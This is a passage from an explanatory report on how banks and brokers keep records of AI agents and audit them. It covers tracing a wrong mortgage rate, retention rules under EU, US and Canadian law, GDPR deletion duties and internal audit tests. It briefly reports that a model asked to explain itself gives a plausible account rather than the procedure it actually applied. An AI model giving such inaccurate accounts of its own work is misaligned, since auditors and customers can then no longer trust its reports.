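Shah and Kathrotia try to make this guesswork unnecessary. Their transfer records, described earlier, give every piece of text an identifier and list which pieces went into and came out of each transfer. An auditor can follow the identifiers back from a wrong answer to the passage it came from, the search that returned that passage and the source document.

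In their test with planted faults, this identified the exact faulty step in 98.3 per cent of cases, compared with 10.8 per cent for records modelled on OpenTelemetry's spans and 16.7 per cent for a log of tool calls. The links between pieces of text mattered most, but the share also fell to 65 per cent without the approvals and the identifiers of the model server's stored data, and to 83.3 per cent without the record of what compaction had changed.

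These results have little bearing on the withdrawn rate. The six kinds of planted fault included hidden instructions in documents, user constraints lost in compaction and approvals used twice, but not outdated documents, poor searches or misread passages. Shah and Kathrotia also haven't tested the records on live systems. An auditor who finds 4.2 in two places would still need a replay to learn which one affected the answer.

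### Reporting a cause that remains undecided

Suppose the trace for 9 June contains the prompt template and the rate sheet's identifier, but not the sheet's version or text. The template doesn't mention 4.2, and the rate service's log has no request from the assistant. This rules out a bad instruction and a failed tool. Either an outdated index or a poor search gave the assistant the May sheet, or the assistant received the June sheet and misread it or invented the figure.

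An engineer tries both sheets in the stored prompt. The assistant gives the wrong answer, 4.2 per cent, in 47 of 50 reruns with the May sheet and in two of 50 with the June sheet. The error is therefore about 24 times as likely with the May sheet, but the probability that either sheet was the cause also depends on how often the search returned it. If tests show that the search returned the June sheet 20 times as often as the May sheet that week, the two explanations are about equally probable.

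The bank could defend a finding that the assistant quoted a withdrawn rate, that reruns with the May sheet reproduce the error far more often than reruns with the June sheet, and that the bank cannot rule out a misreading because of the missing version. It should report the number of reruns, the model version used for them and any assumption about which sheet the search would have returned. If two investigators working separately reached different conclusions, the finding should include both.

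The bank may be able to establish who is responsible for a wrong answer even if it cannot find the cause. If other evidence shows that the assistant received the May sheet, and one team runs both the index and the search, the bank can identify that team as responsible without knowing which of the two failed. It can also remove the old sheet, adjust the search and contact other customers who asked about the rate after 1 June. If a later sample contains fewer wrong rates, the repairs probably helped, but the sample will not show which sheet the assistant read on 9 June.

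## Which records must be kept, and for how long?

The bank could not find the cause of the wrong rate on 9 June because its trace did not include the version of the rate sheet. None of the main EU, US and Canadian rules on AI and financial records clearly requires a bank to record that version. Some require the text of what an institution told its customers, and others require documents on a system's design, testing and approval. An auditor can often use these records to check an answer, but can seldom use them to find out how the agent produced it.

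Five sets of rules matter most for a bank or broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body, oversees US brokerage firms. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks and insurers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, limits what an operator may keep.

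| Rule | Who is bound | What they must keep | How long | From when | Can someone check an answer with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and operators of high-risk systems | Automatic event logs | At least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Only if the provider chose to log the answer |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Business communications and their approvals | At least three years | In force | Yes, against the firm's other records |
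| FINRA Rule 4511 | US broker-dealers | FINRA records that have no period of their own | At least six years | In force | Depends on the record |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions in Canada | An inventory of models, with documentation | No single period | 1 May 2027 | No, but it can show which model was approved |
| GDPR | Organisations handling personal data in the EU | No more than the purpose needs | No longer than the purpose needs | In force | It can require the evidence to go |

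### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its logging duties only to high-risk systems. These are AI systems built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and stand-alone systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about jobs, education and access to essential services. The central requirement, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may be creating a risk or has changed substantially, follow its performance after sale, and monitor it in use.

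Article 12 lists specific fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Its log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database it searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The mortgage assistant's closest equivalent to a reference database is its search index, and in June the bank failed to record which version of a document was in that index. Because Article 12 has no such list for other high-risk systems, one provider might log every retrieved passage and another only times and error codes. Both could argue that they had recorded the relevant events, but an auditor could check individual answers only with the fuller log.

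Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires the operator, which the Act calls the deployer, to do the same. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law, particularly one on personal data, provides otherwise. Each party has to keep only the logs under its own control. If a supplier hosts the assistant and gives the bank only a dashboard, the supplier holds most of the evidence, so the bank needs a contract that entitles it to a copy.

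Six months is short compared with the time customers may have to complain. The log of an answer given on 12 May could be deleted on 12 November, so a customer who finds a £300 charge on her January statement would complain after the log was gone. In Britain, customers can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event. The Act reduces this mismatch for financial institutions by requiring them to keep the logs with the records they hold under EU financial services law, which often must be kept for longer. Providers must also keep a system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator in 2035 might be able to read how an assistant was supposed to work long after the logs of its answers had been deleted.

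Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act sets no figure. The provider must declare the level and the measures it used in the instructions for use. A provider that declares 96 per cent is reporting its system's score on its own test, which may have used none of the bank's policies. An auditor can compare the declared level with the error rate in a random sample of the bank's answers, but cannot use it to determine whether £20,000 was right.

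Many customer assistants will not be subject to these requirements. Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness, and an assistant that explains repayment rules does not do that. Under a separate duty, customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act would not require the bank to log the conversation. If the bank let the same assistant judge whether a couple with two irregular incomes could afford a loan, the system would probably become high-risk. If the supplier had never intended that use, the bank would also take on the provider's duties. Because the bank in this example is British, the Act would apply to it only through business in the EU, for instance if it offered the assistant to borrowers in Ireland.

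The logging duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Commission had proposed that the start date depend on its own later decision that standards and other compliance tools were ready, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

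A system already lawfully on the market on the relevant date is exempt from the new duties until someone significantly changes its design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption could be hard to apply to agents because providers replace models so often. A bank would have to decide whether a new model behind an old alias counts as a significant change.

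### Standards for logging

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a European standard whose reference the Commission has published for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirement of the Act that the standard covers. The main candidate for AI system logging is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that was still a draft in 2025. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a European version alongside it. According to Orrick, difficulties with technical standards contributed to the postponement.

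An international standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act, so a bank designing its logs should check whether the European version has been adopted and published. A draft is still useful as a list of questions. The finished standard has to suit everything from medical scanners to recruitment software, so it is unlikely to specifically require logs to record the version of a mortgage policy. OpenTelemetry's conventions are far more specific about recording what an agent did, but following them has no legal effect under the Act.

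### What US brokers must keep

Under US securities rules, whether a record must be kept depends on the message, not on the system or the level of risk. Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a firm must keep the communications it receives and copies of those it sends, with any approvals, if they relate to its "business as such". It must keep them for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place.

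FINRA's *4511. General Requirements* adds a default period of six years for FINRA records that have no period of their own. According to FINRA's overview *Books and Records*, the period starts when the account closes for records about an account, and when the firm makes the record for other records. The default does not apply to communications, which already have a three-year period.

Neither rule mentions AI, but FINRA applies its existing rules to chatbots that deal with investors. In an answer posted in May 2024, FINRA explained that a chatbot's messages can count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on the number and type of recipients. The firm must supervise them accordingly. *AI Prompts and Responses*, by Diamond and Sheridan, quotes another FINRA answer that holds firms responsible for what they send to investors, whether a person or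 an AI system wrote it. Diamond and Sheridan add that firms must retain these communications under the existing recordkeeping rules.

Suppose the bank's US brokerage arm has an assistant, and an investor asks it what it would cost to sell a fund this month. The assistant replies that the charge is one per cent, and a supervisor approves the reply before it goes out. The firm must keep the question, the reply and the approval. Two years later, an examiner could check the reply against the fund's fee schedule for that month, but could not tell from those three records whether the assistant had read the right schedule, an old one or none.

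The duty also affects which products a firm can buy. FINRA says firms may not allow a type of electronic communication if they cannot meet the recordkeeping requirements for it. A firm therefore cannot use a supplier's chatbot with investors if it cannot keep the conversations, however accurate the chatbot is. A firm can pay a recordkeeping service to hold the records, but it remains responsible for them. The storage must also protect the records as tamper-evident logs do, by either preventing overwriting or keeping an audit trail of changes.

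### Are an employee's prompts records?

It is unsettled whether the same rules cover employees' prompts to AI systems and the replies. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (August 2026) reported that neither the SEC nor FINRA had set retention requirements specific to AI. Diamond and Sheridan give a hypothetical example in which a compliance officer uses a personal ChatGPT account to write a supervisory procedure. The firm adopts it, but it turns out to lack key elements. FINRA asks who wrote it, and nobody has kept the prompts or replies.

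One argument against keeping prompts is that they are commands to software, like database searches or spreadsheet formulas, which nobody treats as communications. Another is that drafting a compliance procedure may not be part of the firm's "business as such", meaning its trading in securities. But a February 2026 ruling weakens the second argument. According to Diamond and Sheridan, a federal court in Illinois rejected Arete Wealth Management's argument that it did not have to retain text messages about compliance and outside sales.

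On the other side, their stronger argument for keeping the exchange with ChatGPT rests on the purpose of the rule. Like an internal memo, the exchange shows what the officer asked for, which warnings came back and how much checking followed. If firms could discard it, staff could hide how they reached a decision by using a chatbot to reach it. They also point out that staff at the company receiving the prompts may review them, which could make the prompts indirect communications with those people. That argument is too broad, because it would also make a formula typed into an online spreadsheet a message to the spreadsheet's maker.

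The rule's form leads to some odd results. If an employee reads an assistant's summary and deletes it, the summary may not be a record. If she pastes it into an email to a colleague about the firm's business, it becomes an internal communication, and the firm must keep it for three years. The firm would then have kept the summary's text but lost most of what could explain it.

The steps inside an agent's run are harder to call communications under the rule than an employee's prompt is. When the brokerage assistant searches for a fee schedule, one program queries another, and no person sends or receives a message. But a record of the search may be more useful to an investigator than the prompt, because it shows which schedule the assistant received.

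SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, asks the SEC in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025) to narrow the rule by excluding "any inputs into and outputs from" AI tools, arguing that they are not communications between people. It complains that the SEC brought more than 90 cases over messages that firms had not kept, with penalties above $2.2 billion, and gave no credit for good-faith efforts to comply. Under its proposal, firms would still have to supervise their staff and could keep more than the rule required.

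The proposal could exempt more than employees' notes. Its draft wording would require broker-dealers to keep messages between customers and people who must register with the firm. An AI assistant that answers investors by itself is not a registered person, so on a literal reading the firm would not have to keep its answers. An examiner would need these answers to check whether investors had received correct information, and they are among the clearest examples of records that firms must keep under the present rule.

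The SEC planned two recordkeeping proposals for October 2026, one of them to clarify or remove the phrase "business as such", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). The recordkeeping duty will not change unless the SEC adopts a final rule. In the meantime, *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) reports that lawyers are advising firms to classify logs of prompts and outputs as business records. Saurack suggests keeping interactions tied to customer information by default, on the existing schedules. Diamond and Sheridan think large penalties over AI prompts are unlikely under the SEC's current leadership, but that leadership could change while a firm still holds a three-year archive.

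### What FINRA suggests but does not require

FINRA's annual oversight reports discuss AI in more detail than its rules do, and readers can easily mistake their suggestions for duties. In the introduction to the 2026 report, published in December 2025, FINRA says that the report creates no new legal requirements and that firms should not infer a duty to adopt any practice beyond existing rules.

FINRA's *GenAI*, the report's section on generative AI, suggests that firms monitor prompts, responses and outputs. This "may include" storing prompt and output logs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors. It also suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, and where a person should oversee them. It warns that complex, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace or explain. In *Emerging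 Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, the FINRA executive in charge of regulatory operations, writes that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes.

FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its member firms now say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). According to the report, "limited auditability" can compound the risks of agents that work with little human checking. The report suggests safeguards that include detailed activity logs, narrow access to other systems, no access to trading or payments, and clear authority to shut an agent down.

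The table applies this division to the reply about the fund's charge.

| Item | Position of a US broker-dealer |
|---|---|
| Investor's question and the assistant's reply | Must keep for three years |
| Supervisor's approval of the reply | Must keep for three years |
| Email forwarding the reply to a colleague | Must keep for three years |
| Employee's prompt to an internal assistant | Disputed; many lawyers advise keeping it |
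| Fee schedule retrieved, tool calls and rejected drafts | No AI-specific rule; FINRA suggests tracking agents' actions |
| Model version | No AI-specific rule; FINRA suggests tracking it |

The suggestions could still matter in an examination, because a binding rule, FINRA Rule 3110, requires firms to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. A firm that lets an assistant answer thousands of investors without keeping any log of its actions has broken no rule about logs, but it may struggle to show that anyone was supervising the assistant.

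### Model risk rules for banks

The SEC and FINRA rules would usually not apply to a mortgage assistant, because it is not part of a broker-dealer's business. Bank supervisors treat such systems as a matter of model risk, the chance of loss or other harm when a bank relies on a model that is wrong or that staff misuse.

OSFI's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and expressly covers AI and machine learning. Canadian institutions will have to keep an inventory of their models and document each one from the reason for adopting it through testing, approval and monitoring to its withdrawal, in proportion to the risk. For the mortgage assistant, these records would resemble the ledger of approvals that Ojewale and colleagues propose. An investigator could learn who had approved the April model, for what use and with which known limits. But the guideline covers models, not individual answers,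 so a bank could comply and still be unable to find what it told a particular customer in May.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that US banks should document their models in enough detail for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and what its assumptions and limits are. In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents. A bank operating in both the US and Canada would therefore have to enter its assistant in the Canadian inventory, but the US model guidance would not cover it. The bank would still have to comply with consumer protection law and meet its general duty to manage risk.

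### Duties to delete

The GDPR prevents an operator from responding to this uncertainty by keeping everything indefinitely. It requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. Britain's version has nearly the same principles. A conversation about a mortgage can include details of a customer's income, debts, divorce and illness, many of them volunteered and irrelevant to the answer.

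People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, but it may refuse to the extent that it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. This exception protects records that the law requires much better than records that are merely useful. If EU financial law obliges a bank to keep its advice to a customer for five years, a request to delete that advice will fail. If the bank has also kept the retrieved passages, rejected drafts and compacted history because an investigator might want them, it has to justify keeping them by its own interests and explain why it needs them for two years rather than two months. The legal obligation must come from EU or member state law, so a firm cannot rely on SEC Rule 17a-4 alone to refuse a European customer.

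Large archives also create privacy duties and security risks. Customers have a right to a copy of their personal data, which can include data about them in a trace. Saurack notes that US broker-dealers must notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their data, whether the breach happened at the firm or at a supplier. Sending full traces to three monitoring companies adds three places where such a breach can happen.

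### A right to an explanation

People also have a reason to want the records kept, because the GDPR lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because she failed an automated credit check.

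The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. The company could instead tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If it believed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

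An operator of a language model needs records to meet that standard. If the bank's assistant refused a loan by itself, the bank could rerun the stored request with the monthly income raised from £2,600 to £2,900 and report that the assistant approved the loan in 48 of 50 runs. Without the stored request, the bank could ask the model to explain the refusal, but the model would give a plausible account rather than the procedure it actually applied. A bank that promptly deleted the inputs to protect customers' privacy could therefore be unable to explain a refusal to the customer.

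The ruling does not cover every answer. Telling a customer that she may repay £20,000 is probably not a decision of this kind. The ruling also does not cover a refusal that a loan officer genuinely reviews. However, the same court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as the automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. An officer who approves whatever the assistant recommends gives the bank little protection. British courts may take the 2025 ruling into account but are not bound by it.

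### When a court stops the deletion

A court can also override an operator's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers had sued the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally removes a deleted conversation within 30 days, but the order required it to keep conversations that users had asked it to erase.

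The order also covered business customers who used OpenAI's models through its API, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. An operator with no part in the dispute could therefore have promised its own customers that OpenAI would delete their questions after 30 days, when the order required OpenAI to keep them. OpenAI said it stored the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it. The duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

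Such an order is an unusually broad litigation hold, a duty to stop deleting evidence relevant to a lawsuit. Most holds are much narrower. In many legal systems the duty begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, before any judge is involved. If the customer with the £300 charge threatens to sue, the bank should suspend deletion of her conversation, that month's policy versions and the settings then in use. It can do this only if its software can pause deletion for one case. If the software can only delete everything after 90 days or delete nothing, the bank must either destroy evidence or keep every other customer's conversations too.

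### What privacy protection costs the auditor

Redaction removes personal details from a record before or after storage. Suppose a customer writes, "My husband Tom has earned £1,900 a month since his operation. We owe £200,000. How much can we repay?" If software removes names, health details and every sum of money, nobody can check the answer. If it removes only "Tom" and the operation, an auditor can still check the repayment figure. But to assess a complaint about whether the mortgage suited the couple, the auditor would need the income, and perhaps the reason it fell. The bank has to decide what to remove based on the checks it expects to make, and those expectations will sometimes be wrong.

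Redaction also makes a replay harder to interpret. If the model originally read a sentence about an operation and the rerun leaves it out, a different result might come from the missing words rather than from chance. The bank can keep a fingerprint of the original text to confirm that a copy supplied by the customer is genuine. But if the text is short and predictable, someone who obtains the fingerprint can work out the text. They could recover a date of birth, for example, by calculating the fingerprint of every possible date until one matches, unless the bank added a secret value to the date before calculating its fingerprint.

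Replacing names with codes removes less of the information the auditor needs. If a customer has the same code in every record, the auditor can still follow her from one conversation to the next, and would notice that she had mentioned an earlier repayment of £5,000. The records remain personal data for the bank because it holds the key to the codes, so it must still delete them eventually.

If the full text is in a separate store, the bank can delete it sooner than the small records that link to it. For example, the bank might keep conversations and retrieved passages for six months, and document versions, model identifiers, times and error codes for three years. An auditor who arrives after a year could tell that the assistant had read version 3 of the policy when version 4 was in force, and could count the other runs in which this happened. The auditor could not learn what those customers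 had asked or what the assistant had told them, unless the bank kept the answers as customer communications. The bank should therefore copy the full run into a case file with its own deletion date when there is a complaint, a lawsuit or a confirmed error.

The bank should also make an exception for the random sample that people have graded. It needs those answers again whenever it changes its model judge, and 1,475 conversations are easier to redact, protect and justify keeping than the full million.

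Restricting who may open the text protects customers without destroying evidence, but it makes the auditor depend on the people who control access. If bank staff choose which conversations to release, they can release only the good ones. An auditor can reduce that risk by drawing identifiers at random from the small records, which contain little personal data, and then asking for the full text of those runs. Some reviewers will never be allowed to read customers' conversations. They can write the test for bank staff to run, but they will see only the result and have to trust whoever ran it.

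Restricting what the provider stores has the same effect. A bank that agrees with its provider that nothing will be stored reduces the risk of a leak, and would not have been covered by the order against OpenAI. But it also gives up the only other copy of what the model received, so if the bank's own software failed to save the prompt on 12 May, the provider cannot supply it.

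## What do auditors ask for, and what have they found?

An auditor may ask a bank for records that the law doesn't require it to keep. The records requested depend on whom the auditor works for and what the auditor has to decide. Four kinds of auditor examine AI agents. One of them, the public audit office, would normally examine a government agency's assistant, not a private bank's.

| Auditor | Works for | Access | Likely question |
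|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | The organisation's board and managers | Staff, systems and traces, but at the provider only what the contract allows | Do our controls keep wrong answers from customers? |
| Financial-statement auditor | Investors and lenders who rely on the accounts | Records that bear on the accounts | Could AI errors materially change the accounts? |
| Public audit office | Legislators and the public | Public bodies, usually by legal right | Does this agency give people accurate answers? |
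| Outside AI assessor | Whoever commissions the work | Whatever the client grants, or only the public website | Does the system pass a stated test? |

Cox (2026), writing for the Institute of Internal Auditors – Australia, defines internal auditing as an independent, objective assurance and advisory service. But the bank employs its internal auditors, so their independence depends on reporting to the board and not to the managers who run the assistant. A public audit office's independence is more secure. The Auditor General of Ontario, for example, heads an independent, non-partisan office of the province's legislature. A nonprofit can test a public chatbot without permission, but it sees only the answers. A firm that the bank hires may see the traces too, but the bank may control what the firm publishes.

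Financial-statement auditors would usually ignore the mortgage assistant. Even if the bank had to refund £300 to each of 10,000 customers, the £3 million would be small in a large bank's accounts. Auditors become interested when AI does part of the bookkeeping. COSO, a group of five US accounting and auditing bodies, publishes the framework that many companies use to design their controls. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes between relying on AI and having a person redo some or all of its work, a distinction that is also useful outside financial auditing. If an agent matches early-repayment charges to mortgage contracts, and a manager approves the entries by looking only at the agent's output, the bank is relying on the AI. It then needs to document the prompt, settings and model version, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked.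 Lighter evidence may do if the manager redoes the matching for all the entries or a sample of them, because the bank is then not relying on the AI.

### What counts as evidence

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, requires its members to base their conclusions on information that is relevant, reliable and sufficient. Information is relevant if it bears on the audit question. A log of response times, for example, is not relevant to whether £20,000 was the right answer. Information is more reliable if the auditor obtained it directly, if an independent source confirms it, or if it came from a well-controlled system. An auditor should therefore extract traces personally instead of accepting a file from the team that runs the assistant. The model's own account of how it reached the figure is weak evidence on all three grounds. Information is sufficient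 if a prudent, informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, applies a similar test to the auditor's own papers. Under its standard AS 1215, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand from the papers what work the auditors did, when they did it, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The papers must also identify who did the work and who reviewed it. The standard doesn't oblige a bank to keep traces of its AI assistant, but it affects how an auditor can test the assistant. A note saying "Checked 60 answers, no problems" would not be enough, because the papers would need the identifiers of the 60 answers, the method of selection, the policy version used to check each answer and the reasons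 for each grade. An auditor who used a model judge would also have to keep its instructions, version and grades.

The PCAOB has issued little that deals with AI directly. Its staff guidance (PCAOB, 2025) gives examples of how to apply a recent rule on electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives its auditor. The rule could matter if a company's evidence included logs from its model provider, because the auditor would have to consider where the logs came from and whether the company could have altered them. According to CalCPA, California's society of accountants, the amendments that introduced such rules cover technology-assisted analysis in general and explicitly do not address AI separately. Board member Christina Ho said the regulator had fallen behind and audit firms needed guidance on validating models and documenting their use (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board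 Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). By May 2026, dozens of letters to the board had put AI near the top of its agenda (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026).

Internal auditors have more guidance. The IIA's AI auditing framework (2024) provides a checklist on how an organisation approaches, manages and reports on AI, and offers only "reasonable assurance", the profession's term for high but not absolute confidence. The institute has since added questionnaires for managers, audit committees and boards, according to IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026). COSO is more specific about records: where AI affects something significant, it calls for logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plugins, and elsewhere for references to sources. A bank that followed this voluntary guidance would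 keep far more than most of the legal rules require. It could still omit the version of the policy, because citing document MP-07 without a version number would count as a reference to a source.

### An internal audit of the mortgage assistant

An internal auditor at the bank might begin with an inventory. COSO advises organisations to list every use of generative AI with its owner, purpose, data sources, model and importance, and to search for "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval. An official list may cover only a small part of what people do. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that auditors checked network records and found that staff had visited 400 AI websites in five months of 2025. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI site the government had approved, accounted for 6 per cent of their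 use of popular generative AI sites. The bank's auditor could compare the official list with network records and suppliers' invoices, and might learn that branch staff paste customers' questions into a free chatbot, whose answers would leave no trace in the bank's systems.

The scope of this audit is the million answers that the assistant gave to website customers in September. An answer counts as wrong if the bank's records contradict a claim that could change what the customer does, and the board has set a limit of 5 per cent on wrong answers. The auditor should settle these terms before seeing any results. COSO would also have the bank consider whether generative AI is the right tool for each task. Ordinary software can multiply a balance by a percentage without error, so the auditor might ask why the bank uses a language model for that.

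The auditor then examines the design of the controls, checking whether each would prevent or catch an error if everyone carried it out. One control requires the policy team to replace an outdated document in the search index within a working day. To confirm how this works, the auditor follows one policy change from approval to the index. Another control requires approval for every new prompt template. COSO recommends separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its settings, but the auditor finds that the engineer who edits the templates can also approve them. To test whether the first control works in practice, the auditor compares the dates of all seven policy changes in September with the dates the index changed.

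For the reconstruction test, the auditor draws 60 answers at random from the website's record of messages sent. The store of traces would be easier to sample, but it omits answers that have no trace. For each answer, the auditor tries to recover the question, the full prompt, the passage and its version, the results of the tool calls, the template and the model version, and checks whether together they lead to the message the customer received.

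The last test is an independent regrading. Loan officers already grade a random sample of answers each month and report an error rate of 4 per cent. The auditor has people outside the mortgage department regrade 400 of those answers without seeing the officers' grades. The regraders confirm 15 of the 16 errors the officers found, reject one and find 11 more. An 11-to-1 split in the disagreements would rarely arise by chance, so the officers are probably missing errors.

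The table gives invented results for the whole audit.

| Test | Result | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Branch staff use an unlisted chatbot | The bank's list is incomplete | Whether other unlisted tools exist |
| Control design | One engineer can edit and approve a template | The control cannot reliably stop an unapproved change | Whether any such change caused a wrong answer |
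| Control in operation | Six of seven policy changes reached the index in time | The control failed once in September | Whether it will work in October |
| Reconstruction | 51 of 60 answers | About 7 to 27 per cent of September's answers lack a full record | Whether those answers were right |
| Regrading | 26 of 400 answers wrong | The error rate was about 4 to 9 per cent | Whether it exceeded the 5 per cent limit, and what caused the errors |

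The regrading gives a best estimate of 6.5 per cent, which is above the board's limit, but the margin of error extends below that limit. The auditor can therefore report that the bank has not shown it meets the limit, but would need a larger sample to say the bank has breached it.

### What to write when reconstruction fails

An auditor who cannot reconstruct a selected answer should not replace it with one that has a complete trace, because that would hide the fault the test is meant to find. When financial auditors cannot examine a selected item in any suitable way, US standards generally require them to count it as a failure of the control. The internal auditor should likewise count the nine answers here as failures of record-keeping, but must not add them to the count of wrong answers.

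Internal auditors usually build a finding from what should have happened, what did happen, the cause and the effect. For the nine answers, the report might read:

> The bank's logging rule requires a complete trace for every answer. Internal Audit could not reconstruct nine of 60 randomly selected answers. Six of the nine have traces that omit the document version, and three have no trace. Engineers attribute the gaps to a software update on 3 September, but Internal Audit has not confirmed this. The bank's records show that eight of the nine answers were right and one was wrong. Internal Audit cannot determine whether the assistant used the current policy for any of the nine. The bank therefore cannot identify other customers who may have received the same wrong answer for the same reason.

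The sentence about the current policy needs the most care. "Internal Audit found no evidence that the assistant used an outdated policy" would also be true, but most readers would take it as reassurance. If the bank had no logging rule, the missing traces would not breach anything, so the auditor would report them as a limit on the audit and recommend that the bank adopt a rule. Similarly, when financial-statement auditors cannot obtain enough evidence about something that could matter to the accounts, they formally qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

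### What executives say about their own AI

In May 2026, Workiva, which sells "audit-ready" software for financial reporting, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals in several regions, including 847 senior executives. In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 84 per cent of the executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review. Of all the executives, 45 per cent were very confident and 39 per cent somewhat confident, according to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*. The finding concerned AI output in annual reports, not answers to customers, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*.

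In the same survey, 26 per cent of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that reached investors, other outsiders or the board. Accounting Today calls the executives' confidence probably false, but the two figures can both be right, because the 26 per cent is a share of executives and not an error rate. An executive whose company found one mistake in 10,000 passages counts the same as one whose company found 500. The figure also depends on how hard internal auditors looked, and a company that never checked its AI output would have no errors to report. Such companies may be common, since *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works.

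Grant Thornton, which sells audit and advisory services, asked 950 US business leaders in February and March 2026 whether their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 78 per cent lacked "strong confidence" that it could. The company's press release changes this to "full confidence", which is a higher bar. The report breaks down only the share who were "very confident", so the 78 per cent may include many people who thought they would probably pass. The "very confident" share was 7 per cent at organisations still piloting AI and 74 per cent at those that had fully integrated it. The release adds that it uses "audit" only conceptually, so respondents may have had different examinations in mind.

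A survey by another accounting firm, Schellman, produced nearly the opposite result. Accounting Today reports that 74 per cent of the AI governance professionals surveyed believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit immediately. Those respondents run the programmes that such an audit would examine, which may explain some of the difference. In the same survey, 65 per cent reported an AI incident or near miss in the past two years. None of these surveys involved checking AI answers, and the firms behind them benefit if executives worry about audits.

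### Medical notes in Ontario

Public audit offices have published more direct evidence. Ontario's auditor examined how the province chose suppliers of AI scribes, which listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and write the medical note. Supply Ontario, the procurement agency, had sent every supplier the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The auditor reviewed their comments on the 20 approved suppliers.

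| Error in the notes | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented information or changes to treatment | 9 of 20 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one note | 17 of 20 |

Every approved system made at least one kind of error. Some notes reported that the doctor had found no masses, or that the patient was anxious, when nobody had mentioned either. The graders could establish this without a trace because the recordings showed what had been said.

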